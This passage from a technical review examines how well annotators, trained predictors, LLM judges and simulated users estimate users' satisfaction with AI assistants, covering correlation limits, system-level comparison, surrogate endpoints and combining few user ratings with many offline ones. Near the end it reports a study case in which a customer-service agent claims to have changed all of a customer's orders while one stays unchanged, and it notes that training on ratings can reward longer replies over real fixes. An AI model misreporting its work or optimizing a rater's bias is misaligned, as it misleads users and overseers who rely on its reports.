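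For estimating overall satisfaction, the best source is the users' own rating at the end of the conversation, at least for a sample of them. Annotators' scores can extend this to more conversations, but only after a comparison with users' ratings of whole dialogues. A researcher who has both can fit

dialogue rating = a + b₁ · mean turn + b₂ · lowest turn + b₃ · last turn

on one group of users and test it on another. In a one-turn dialogue the mean, the lowest and the last turn are identical, so only dialogues with two or more turns can show how much each one matters. If the formula predicts new users' ratings no better than the plain mean does, the researcher should use the mean.

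## Replacing annotators with trained predictors and language models

Annotators can rate only a small share of a busy assistant's turns. To score the rest, developers used to train statistical models on annotators' ratings. Many now prompt a large language model, called an LLM judge, to rate the turns. They usually check either kind of model against annotators, whose ratings are themselves a proxy for users' satisfaction. Even if the model's ratings match annotators' well, and annotators' ratings match users' well, the model's may not match users' well.

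### How much correlation survives two steps

On Alexa, annotators' RQ ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.76, and a model's predictions correlated with annotators' ratings at 0.79. It is tempting to conclude that the model measures user satisfaction about as well as the annotators do. The general formula is

r(model, users) = r(model, annotators) · r(annotators, users) + p · √[(1 − r(model, annotators)²) · (1 − r(annotators, users)²)]

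Here *p* is the partial correlation, which measures how closely the model's scores follow users' scores after removing what the annotators' ratings predict of each. If what remains is uncorrelated, *p* is 0 and the correlation between the model's and users' scores is the product of the other two correlations, 0.79 × 0.76, or about 0.60. But *p* can be anything from −1 to 1, and the square root is 0.40, so the correlation could be as low as 0.20 or almost 1.

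A correlation can be treated as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for each set of ratings. The annotators' arrow is about 41° from the users', and the model's is about 38° from the annotators'. The angle between the model's arrow and the users' could therefore be anywhere from under 3° to about 78°.

A model's correlation with users' ratings can realistically be higher or lower than the product of two other correlations, the model's with annotators' ratings and the annotators' with users' ratings. It can be higher when annotators are noisy, because the model learns what they have in common and not their individual errors. In the August 2019 figures for IQ ratings, annotators agreed with each other at 0.26, which gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.51, and their ratings correlated with users' at 0.36. A model that predicted the annotators' noise-free consensus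 perfectly would correlate with their actual ratings at 0.72, making the product 0.26. Its correlation with users' ratings would be 0.50, higher than the annotators' own 0.36. RQ ratings contain too little noise for this to help much.

When a model learns a bias that annotators share, such as a liking for polite replies, its correlation with annotators rises but its correlation with users does not. The correlation with users is then lower than the product of the model's correlation with annotators and the annotators' correlation with users.

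Because the annotators' ratings correlate with users' ratings at 0.76, a model's ratings would need to correlate with the annotators' at about 0.98 to guarantee a correlation of even 0.6 with users' ratings. Collecting some user ratings and testing the model on those is far easier.

### The 2019 turn predictor

The 0.79 comes from *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, whose model predicted the average of three annotators' RQ ratings from measurements in Alexa's logs. Some of these were standard, such as the speech recognizer's confidence, the length of the request and response, and the time until the user spoke again. The Amazon researchers added five new kinds:

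- how similar the user's next request is to this one, which can reveal a rephrasing
- how many words the request and the response share
- how popular the topic is among all Alexa users
- whether the response contains an apology or refusal, such as "sorry I don't know how to do that"
- how varied the topics in the session have been

In the dialogue about the hits and the evening appointment, the assistant's apology and the user's rephrased request after it would both be signs that the calendar request failed.

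Gradient boosting gave the best overall results. This method adds up many small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier trees left. Here are its correlations with annotators and its F1 scores for dissatisfying turns:

| Turns | Correlation with annotators | F1, dissatisfying turns |
|---|---|---|
| Domains with independent requests | 0.795 ± 0.010 | 0.77 |
| Domains with connected turns | 0.792 ± 0.037 | 0.78 |
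| A new skill, absent from training (200 turns) | 0.670 ± 0.064 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell on the new skill, and it would have fallen much further without the check for apologies, to about 0.50. That is a slender basis for judging an unfamiliar service. A system that fails without apologizing, like the one that cheerfully called Chris instead of Christina, would slip past it. (The F1 score did not fall, perhaps because failures were more common on the new skill, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.)

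On familiar domains with independent requests, topic popularity helped most, raising the correlation from 0.74 to 0.80. Popular requests presumably succeed more often. But popularity doesn't measure how well the assistant answered a particular request.

Two of the measurements also require the user's next request, so the model can't use them for the last turn of a session or for a response that no user has seen.

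The 0.76 came from turns in a user study and the 0.79 from turns in random logs, so even the lower limit of 0.20 isn't guaranteed for the logs. The researchers had 950 turns with users' own scores and could apparently have run the model on them, but they reported only its correlation with annotators.

### Learning from the user's next words

Ghazarian and colleagues tried to replace annotators' ratings with labels based on what the user said next. In 6,215 Alexa chats, they labelled each response with the sentiment of the utterance that followed, on a scale from −3 to 3, and added a point if the user carried on talking. They then trained a language model, BERT, to predict this label from the conversation up to and including the response. The trained evaluator doesn't need the next utterance, so it can score responses that nobody has answered.

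For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on 500 chats in which an annotator had marked every response as appropriate or not. These are the two models' correlations with annotators' labels:

| Trained on | Real users' chats | Paid testers' chats | Written chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Sentiment and whether the user continued | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

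Five older automatic measures scored between −0.11 and 0.11. The evaluator trained on sentiment generalized better to other kinds of chat, even though it was trained without quality labels.

The trained evaluator's correlation of 0.22 with annotators is almost no evidence of how well it predicts users' ratings. In the same Alexa chats, annotators' average turn scores correlated with users' ratings of the conversation at only 0.16. If both figures described the same items, the evaluator's correlation with users could be anything from −0.93 to almost 1. The average sentiment of users' actual utterances correlated with their ratings at 0.38, but that result doesn't measure the trained evaluator. The evaluator may well agree with users more than with annotators, since it learned from users' reactions, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

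Nam and colleagues at Google used a language model to score the sentiment of developers' follow-up prompts to a coding assistant. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model at first labeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the error log. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral sentiment score. The association between the two was statistically significant and equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, but with so few turns the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, even assuming the turns are independent. The other 92% of turns gave no signal, and a developer who says nothing may be content or may have given up.

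*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, because ChatGPT users had marked which responses dissatisfied them. The data contain 107 English dialogues with 824 user messages, 17.8% of which followed a response the user had marked. The scores below are roughly the percentage of a model's warnings that are correct, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Random guessing would score 17.8.

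| What the model received | GPT-5.1, no training | Small trained BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| The response | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| The user's next message | 25.9 | 33.1 |
| Both | 19.9 | 33.0 |
| The user's previous and next messages | 23.7 | 33.2 |

GPT-5.1 could barely predict from a response alone whether the user disliked it. Its predictions were better when it was given only the user's next message, but including the response as well removed the improvement. In one case, the user sent a line of code after an explanation of a search function, and GPT models given both messages mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction.

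The trained model's lead over GPT-5.1 may be overstated because Saito and colleagues split the data by message, so parts of one dialogue could be in both the training and test sets. A model could learn from this overlap that conversations about a certain topic went badly, although Saito and colleagues argue that the overlap is harmless because each item contains at most one earlier message. Splitting by user would remove the overlap.

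### Language models against users' own ratings

Wang and colleagues collected the most detailed turn ratings of this kind. They recruited 115 Chinese speakers, mostly students, who planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant. The participants had set tasks but were asked to follow their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, they scored every response from 1 to 5. A 3 meant that the response gave some inspiration but lacked detail, and participants had to pick a reason for any score of 3 or less. They rated 8,060 turns, with an average score of 4.23.

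Wang and colleagues tested judges on 6,474 of these turns from 90 users. Five generic judges received only the conversation. Another judge also received a profile of the user and a "memory" that a language model had written from the user's ratings in the other three kinds of task. The memory described what separated the user's 3s from 4s and 4s from 5s. The researchers then adjusted this judge's scores to follow the user's past distribution of ratings. All the judges ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

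| Method | Correlation with users | F1, dissatisfying turns |
|---|---|---|
| Five generic judges | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| The user's own scores on similar earlier turns | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

About 16% of all collected turns were dissatisfying. If the test turns had a similar proportion, a program that called every turn dissatisfying would have an F1 of about 0.27. Four of the five generic judges did no better.

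In the second row, copying the scores that the user gave to similar requests in the past, without judging the new response, gives a correlation of 0.33. Much of the judge's 0.36 could therefore come from information about how generously each user rates. That information would help estimate a user's average satisfaction, but not identify which responses the user disliked. The judge's higher F1 suggests that its scores also reflect something about individual responses. Correlating the scores within each user would show how much.

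Adding a memory of the user's history improved the judge's correlation more than switching to a stronger model did. On a subset of 20 users, the Qwen judge's correlation was 0.14 without a memory and 0.30 with one, and adjusting the scores raised it to about 0.34. Replacing Qwen with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised it to 0.42. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4-mini without a memory, which might also have done better than 0.14.

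Participants rated 70 turns each on average, so a memory built from one participant's history on three of the four kinds of task requires about 50 ratings, and few customers will supply that many.

Users were even harder to predict in a study of AI-written research reports. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from five papers, suggests ways to tailor an answer, and writes a report. They first developed automatic measures of its quality, with a language model as the judge. For each measure, one team member rated 30 to 50 outputs, and the team revised the prompts until the judge agreed with those ratings often enough. The final agreement was between 82% and 97% for most measures.

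Then 21 computer science researchers tried the tool in 90-minute interviews and gave 1,044 judgements. They liked 73% of what they saw. The rest had faults that the automatic measures had missed. For instance, some profiles attributed to all of a person's work something that applied to only one paper, and some of the suggested actions were too narrow.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether judges could catch these faults when told what to look for. For each type of fault, they matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them similar in style, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four language models received the same material as the user, along with a definition of the fault and six examples, and none beat that baseline. Giving them fewer examples didn't help, and neither did dropping the definitions and asking only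 whether the user would be satisfied.

This is strong evidence against using such judges unchecked, but it doesn't prove that they had no information about the users. Some types of fault must have had few examples. With 90 items, a judge would need about 76% accuracy to beat a baseline of 67% at the 5% level, and more after correcting for several tests. A judge that ranked outputs slightly better than chance could easily miss that threshold. But because the liked and disliked outputs came from the same person, no judge could score well just by identifying which users were easy to please.

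Potteiger found a stronger relation in customer support. GPT-5.4 read conversations from the fundraising platform and estimated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. A separate prompt classified the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative. Across the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the ratings correlated at 0.47 with the satisfaction estimate and at 0.36 with tone. The interval for the difference between these correlations was 0.09 to 0.18.

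The estimate agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation was favourable (a 4 or 5). But 91% of the ratings were favourable, so a program that always said "favourable" would have matched it. The results for the 355 low ratings are more informative:

| | Satisfaction estimate | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Low ratings found | 31% | 30% |
| Warnings that were correct | 51% | 29% |

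About half of the conversations flagged by the satisfaction estimate had a low rating, compared with one in eleven of all rated conversations, so using the flags would save a reviewer a lot of reading. But the estimate missed about 245 of the 355 dissatisfied customers. One had paid twice, sent proof and got no refund. The customer gave the conversation a 1 and called it "a definite run around", but the customer's tone was neutral and the model estimated a 4.

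(The paper also says that tone agreed with customers 74% of the time. The other figures imply about 87%, so it may have drawn the line between favourable and unfavourable differently there.)

Potteiger works for the company whose software did the labelling. The study shows that asking a model about satisfaction works better than asking it about tone. Because the study had no human annotators, it leaves open whether a person reading the same text would have found more than 31% of the unhappy customers.

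### Simulated users

Some researchers have a language model play the user and rate the assistant. The best published figure is from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or document writing. Simulators given a profile of the person, including their background and writing style, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. That is close to what annotators achieved on Alexa and the bus line. Tutoring and document writing both have a definite purpose, which probably helps.

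In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators instead of only prompting them. Before writing the user's next message, each simulator writes a private thought about the assistant's response and a score from 1 to 5. The training data were real ChatGPT conversations. Users had not recorded thoughts or scores, so Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied them. In the main test, training raised the correlation between the simulators' scores and Gemini's by 0.03 to 0.05, to at most 0.45.

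Agreement with Gemini's guess about a user is another substitute for the user's own rating. The more useful result is that the trained simulators' ratings also matched human judgements better than those of prompted models of the same size, on conversations that real users had rated. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* are not based on any real person's ratings.

### What more context can supply

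A language model rating a dialogue from its log lacks much of what the user knew, but some of that information can be added to the prompt. In a laboratory study the researcher knows the user's goal, and in a live service the earlier conversation may reveal it. Support teams also have records outside the conversation. Potteiger's model had no waiting times or ticket data, and a record of whether the refund arrived might have helped it identify some of the polite but unhappy customers.

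Prior knowledge is harder to infer. Whether an explanation is useful depends on what the reader already knew, and a list of their papers is only a rough guide to that. The judges of research reports had the papers and still failed. Taste shows up best in past ratings, as with the personal memories, but a new user has none, and a short description of the person is a poor replacement. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave LLM judges descriptions of people and found low and inconsistent agreement with those people's own preferences. Human outsiders did about as badly, which suggests that the descriptions left out what mattered.

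The log also omits some influences on users' ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A judge can't know what the user expected unless someone asked the user beforehand.

Extra context can also mislead the judge. *APM* (2026), a study of personalized writing style, told a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses higher scores. A developer whose judge receives user profiles can check whether it rewards a familiar tone by including a few such responses in the test and seeing if they score well.

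### How to validate a judge

The judge must be tested on turns that users rated themselves, and none of these users' ratings may have influenced its prompt, examples, training data or cutoff. If the judge uses each person's rating history, the researcher needs two tests, one on later conversations by people whose history it has and one on newcomers. Most customers will be newcomers, and the first result doesn't apply to them.

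The judge should then compete with some very simple rules:

- For accuracy, the rule is to give every turn the commoner answer.
- For F1 on dissatisfying turns, it is to flag every turn.
- For a correlation, it is to predict each user's past average, if the judge has access to past ratings.

Several annotators should also rate the same turns from the same material, to show how well people can do. Researchers often leave out one rater at a time, then compare both that rater and the judge with the consensus of the others. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of persuasive writing matched or beat the person left out with a probability of 0.84. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) used a similar method for ratings of communication skills. Its judge correlated with the human consensus at 0.76, towards the upper end of the range for individual raters.

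These results support replacing one annotator with a judge. For satisfaction, researchers need to correlate both the judge and each annotator with the user's own rating instead of the consensus. Otherwise a judge can look better than people just because people disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. They agreed with the judges 59% of the time but with each other only 47%. The study didn't ask users how satisfied they were, so the judges could have been closer to users' actual satisfaction or only closer to the average annotator's opinion. Part of the difference may also come from ties, which annotators declared in 22% of ratings, one judge in under 1% of pairs, and the other in about 7%.

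A judge that is good only on clear cases may still be useful for those. Dong and colleagues let judges attach a certainty level to their judgments, and the judges did better than human outsiders on the high-certainty cases. In the study of paired dialogues, the two judges agreed on 74% of pairs and matched annotators on 83% of those, excluding ties. A developer could have the judge score such cases and, for the rest, use annotators or ask the users directly. The validation report should then give the share of turns the judge scored, because the uncertain cases may include many of the dissatisfied users.

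A validated judge also needs rechecking when the assistant gains new functions or the developer changes the judge's model or prompt. The 2019 predictor's correlation with annotators fell by 0.12 on a single new skill. Regularly collecting a small sample of user ratings would reveal a similar drop in the judge's correlation with those ratings.

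## Using offline ratings to compare systems

Developers usually collect offline ratings to help them decide something, such as whether to release a new version of an assistant. They may have user ratings for the old version but few or none for the new one, because hardly anyone has used it. Annotators or a language model can rate both. If their ratings correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings of the old version, that would show only that they can tell the old version's better responses from its worse ones. Releasing whichever version they rate higher also assumes that their ratings are too high or too low by the same amount for both versions, and a new style of answering can change that amount.

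### How good turn ratings can pick the wrong system

Suppose two versions of an assistant handle the same four requests, and version B gives longer replies. Annotators take length as a sign of thoroughness and give each of B's replies an extra point. Users don't care about length:

| Request | A, user | A, annotator | B, user | B, annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the latest hits | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
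| Give tomorrow's temperature | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cancel the evening appointment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Set a timer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The correlation between annotators' and users' ratings is 1 within each version and 0.82 across all eight turns, which is higher than the Alexa result. Yet on average users rate A half a point above B, while annotators rate B half a point above A. If the developer had changed only the speech recognizer, the annotators' preference for long replies would have raised both averages by about the same amount and would not have distorted the comparison.

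Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, distinguishes two cases in which a language model judges both versions in an experiment. If the judge is equally accurate for both, its errors change the size of the measured difference but not its direction. If it is more accurate for one version than the other, the direction can reverse. For example, suppose that 70% of version A's turns and 60% of version B's satisfy users, and that the judge approves 80% of satisfying turns and 20% of the others. It then approves 62% of A's turns and 56% of B's, so A is still ahead. But if B's polished style leads the judge to approve 40% of its unsatisfying turns, B's approval rate rises to 64%, and B is rated above A even though it satisfies users less often.

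An LLM judge can agree closely with human ratings and still miss a real difference between systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data. In its example, a student tells an interview-practice tool to write more plainly, which improves the tool's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it. Because the judge favors longer feedback, its scores show no improvement (−0.08 points). Yet its agreement with human scores is 0.83, on a statistic that is lower when one rater scores more generously than the other.

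Arawjo also found a false difference in real data. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed fairly well with those of trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

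### Correlation across systems

All the correlations between annotators and users so far compare individual turns or dialogues. To find out whether annotators rank systems as users do, a researcher needs a system-level correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculate this by averaging each system's scores and correlating the averages. In the example above, the turn-level correlation is 0.82, but the system-level correlation is −1.

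An automatic score that is a poor guide to single answers can still rank systems correctly if it isn't biased towards any of them, because averaging many answers cancels random errors. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, compared an automatic score with people's judgements of answers to questions. The correlation was only 0.31 for one system's answers, but across systems the average scores followed the average judgements well.

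With two systems, the system-level correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless there is a tie. Fisher's method gives these intervals around an observed correlation of 0.9:

| Number of systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

A researcher needs about 16 systems to have an 80% chance of showing that the system-level correlation is above 0.6 if its true value is 0.9, and 51 if it is 0.8. Rating more turns makes each system's average more precise but doesn't add systems. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of computer-written text, found that all the sentence-level correlations were statistically significant, but most of the system-level correlations from the same data were not.

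Few companies have 16 different assistants, but a company may have 16 past versions of one. Versions that share a model are not fully independent, so each adds less evidence than a separate assistant would. *GAUGE* compared 25 AI agents, some of which were the same model at different settings. A language-model judge, which could see the agents' actions as well as their messages, ranked them in nearly the same order as their verified success rates. In one run the correlation was 0.93, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.98 from resampling whole models.

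A high system-level correlation can also come mostly from easy comparisons. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the main judge in *GAUGE* ranked the less successful one higher in 0.9% of pairs. For closer pairs this rose to 31%, and averaging four judges didn't help because they tended to make the same mistakes. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar pattern for ROUGE-1, which works like ROUGE-2 but counts single words. New summarization systems typically improved on earlier ones by about 0.5 points, but for pairs less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human rankings.

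Developers mostly compare versions that are close in quality, so they should validate ratings on close pairs. They can also decline to rank two versions when the difference in ratings is within sampling error. In *GAUGE*, doing so halved the judge's error rate on close pairs to 14.8% but left more than half of those pairs unranked.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, and call it a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main criterion is that, for patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome shouldn't depend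 on the treatment they received.

For an assistant, this means turns with the same annotator score should satisfy users equally, whichever version produced them. This isn't true in the invented example: of the replies that annotators scored 5, users gave a 5 to the one from A but only a 4 to each of the three from B.

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They required the treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than the surrogate and outcome being correlated. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a surrogate can favor the wrong treatment even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group. In their example, hormone replacement therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol,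 and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomized trial found that the therapy increased cardiac events, presumably because it did harm in some other way.

The 2019 Alexa predictor could have a similar problem because it uses an apology as a sign of failure. Apologies do correlate with dissatisfaction in the logs, but a developer who removed them from the system's responses would raise the predicted scores without fixing any failed requests.

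Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of medical reporting guidelines, describes them as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Another approach is to gather many past trials and check whether larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the outcome. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy and shows that it is logically independent of surrogacy under Prentice's criteria, so ratings can pass one test and fail the other.

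An assistant's developer could collect past changes for which it has both annotators' and users' ratings, and compare each change's effect on the two. These changes should resemble the one being considered. Baker and Kramer warn against using a surrogate validated on one class of drugs to assess another. Similarly, a developer would learn little from twenty improvements to speech recognition about whether annotators' ratings can predict how a change of tone affects users' ratings.

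### Offline scores and live experiments

Companies often evaluate changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) checked how well offline scores predicted the results of such tests for an AI assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier on logs to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They had each version of the assistant respond to the same 4,832 examples and averaged the classifier's scores. A calibration step then converted the difference between two versions' averages into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

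Li and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it and the live test both showed a clear effect in the same direction. By that rule, the scores performed as follows:

| | Raw classifier score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| F1, 286 comparisons, some from development | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| F1, 113 later comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Later predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

The calibrated score did about as well on the later experiments as on the earlier ones, but the raw score's F1 fell by more than half. A team that had checked the raw score only on the earlier experiments would have had good reason to trust it.

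The 113 later comparisons came from only eight experiments, and some of the comparisons shared a version. Li and colleagues had computed the predictions before the experiments ran, but they planned the analysis after seeing the results. Agreement was strongest when the two versions used models of different capability. Li and colleagues use the scores to choose which versions to test live, but still rely on live tests to decide what to launch. The target was engagement, which isn't the same as satisfaction, since a user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

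Evidence from outside the field of assistants is mixed. Schultzberg analyzed 183 changes from a public archive of experiments by the website Upworthy and found only a weak relation between offline scores and live results, although both were measured precisely. A rule designed to limit the risk of releasing a useless or harmful change required an A/B test for all 183. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive and found that raw outputs from a language model recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the outputs to human results recovered the rest. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed product strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with the strategies' live results.

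None of these four studies compared annotators' satisfaction ratings with the satisfaction of live users. A developer who wants to rely on annotators for release decisions will have to collect these comparisons from their own experiments.

### Selecting and training on a rating

Choosing a system because of its high rating makes that rating less trustworthy. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for an assistant and keeps the one with the highest offline score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen prompt will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If offline scores and user satisfaction have a correlation of 0.6 across systems, its expected advantage in satisfaction is only 1.1 standard deviations. The chosen prompt is still probably better than average, but part of its score came from luck or from traits that only the annotators like. Rating it again on new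 turns would remove the luck but not the annotators' bias.

Training a system on the ratings can do more damage, because training reinforces whatever raises them. Suppose fixing failed requests would raise both users' and annotators' scores by 0.1 points, while lengthening replies would raise annotators' scores by 0.3 and leave users' unchanged. Training on annotators' scores will favour longer replies. The original correlation between users' and annotators' scores came from responses that no one had optimized to please annotators, so it may not hold for the new ones.

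Chaganty and colleagues describe a series of summarization contests in which developers tuned their systems until the systems' ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but people's ratings of the systems hardly improved. In machine translation, optimizing an automatic score has even made human ratings worse.

Developers can keep some ratings out of training, preferably ones from annotators given different instructions, and use them only for the final comparison. They also need to keep testing changes on users. As Schultzberg points out, a company that releases every high-scoring change and rejects every low-scoring one without an experiment will never learn if the scores have stopped working. A/B tests on a random sample of those changes would reveal the problem.

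### Adding a few user ratings to many offline ones

A developer who can try the new version on a small number of users doesn't have to choose between their ratings and the annotators'. The users' ratings can correct the annotators' bias, while the annotators' ratings reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few users. Chaganty and colleagues do this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. For each version, the estimate of average satisfaction is

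estimate = ȳ + b · (X̄ − x̄)

Here ȳ is users' average rating of the turns they rated, x̄ is the average offline rating of those turns, and X̄ is the average offline rating of all turns. The slope *b* is how much users' ratings rise, on average, when offline ratings rise by one point.

For example, suppose users rate 100 of a version's 10,000 turns, with an average of 3.9. Annotators give those 100 turns an average of 4.2 and all 10,000 an average of 4.0, so the sampled turns were apparently better than usual. If *b* is 0.8, the estimated user average for all 10,000 turns is 3.9 + 0.8 · (4.0 − 4.2), or 3.74. If annotators give every reply an extra point for length, both of their averages rise equally and the estimate doesn't change.

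Prediction-powered inference extends the same idea to other statistics and to significance tests. Its basic version sets *b* to 1, which can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the annotators when the offline ratings are poor. This happens, for example, if users' and annotators' ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.32. Newer versions therefore estimate *b* from the data.

If *n* of the *N* turns have user ratings and *r* is the correlation between the two kinds of rating, the combined estimate is as precise as one from this many user ratings alone:

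effective number = n / [1 − r² · (1 − n/N)]

With 100 user ratings, this gives:

| Turns with offline ratings | Effective number if r = 0.76 | Effective number if r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 141 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 208 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 234 | 111 |

With ample offline ratings, the effective number of user ratings approaches n / (1 − r²), where n is the actual number and r is the correlation between offline and user ratings. Each user rating then provides as much information as about 2.4 user ratings alone if r is 0.76, as for RQ on Alexa, and about 1.1 if r is 0.32, as for IQ on Alexa. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and not if it is below 0.2. By that rule, RQ on Alexa (r² = 0.58) and the bus line ratings (0.44) are worth adding to users' ratings, and IQ on Alexa (0.10) is not.

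Suppose users' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two versions. Without offline ratings, this takes about 392 user ratings per version. With ample offline ratings, it takes about 166 if they correlate with users' scores at 0.76, and 352 if they correlate at 0.32. More offline ratings can't reduce these numbers further. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that the number of human ratings needed with a judge is at least 1 − r² times the number needed without one, where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings.

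The method depends on several assumptions:

- The turns with user ratings must be a random sample of all the turns. Survey responses from the 6% of customers who chose to answer don't qualify. Kim shows that some turns can have a higher chance of selection, as long as the researcher sets those chances and weights the ratings accordingly.

- Annotators or the judge must rate all turns in the same way, without knowing which ones users rated. Nobody should use these users' ratings to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on those turns than on the rest.

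- The formula treats turns as independent. If each user rates many turns, the researcher should sample whole users and resample them to find the interval.

- Each version needs its own user ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version and advises against using the method with fewer than 15. If each user rates several turns, it would be safer to apply these minimums to users.

In Arawjo's interview-practice tool example, human scores for 15 randomly chosen items per version were enough to show the improvement. The corrected estimate was 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. This sample was fairly typical, though some other samples of 15 would not have shown it.

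The savings are often smaller in practice. Chaganty and colleagues reduced the number of human judgements needed to evaluate summaries and answers by only 7 to 13%. Their automatic scores correlated weakly with people's judgements, which were also noisy. If users' scores have a reliability of 0.7, even perfect offline ratings can make each score worth at most about 3.3 scores used alone.

Collecting more user ratings where annotators predict users poorly also helps. In Kim's example, offline ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings for one half of the items and 30% for the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94 with the best split (33 from the first half and 61 from the second) and 195 with a badly chosen one. But the best split rarely saves much compared with sampling both halves equally. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic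 Scores* (2026) recommends starting simply, by using automatic scores to choose which items people should rate, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

### Whether satisfaction is the right target

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction can lead to a bad decision if satisfied users didn't get what they needed. In *GAUGE*, human satisfaction ratings were unrelated to success across 150 customer-service conversations (Spearman correlation −0.15, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01 if the conversations are independent). In one conversation, the customer asks to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple shirt. The agent reports that it has done so, but one order is unchanged. The human raters give the conversation an average of 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction.

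Language models played the customers in these conversations, each with an assigned character such as an impatient or an anxious shopper. Three lay people rated the conversations, reading only the visible messages and not knowing whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate how it felt to be served and not the mechanics, which makes the lack of correlation less surprising. The researchers also deliberately handicapped some of the agents. One agent, which they cut off after a few steps, completed no tasks but still got an average rating of 4.6.

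*GAUGE* is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't judge success from how a conversation feels. It is much weaker evidence about real customers, who would have been less satisfied once the wrong T-shirt arrived. It also included a small check in which real people rated maths tutoring. People who need a tutor often can't tell when the tutor is wrong. In this check, 12 of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 had reached a wrong answer, and one person gave a 10 to a tutor who said the answer was 165 when it was 330.

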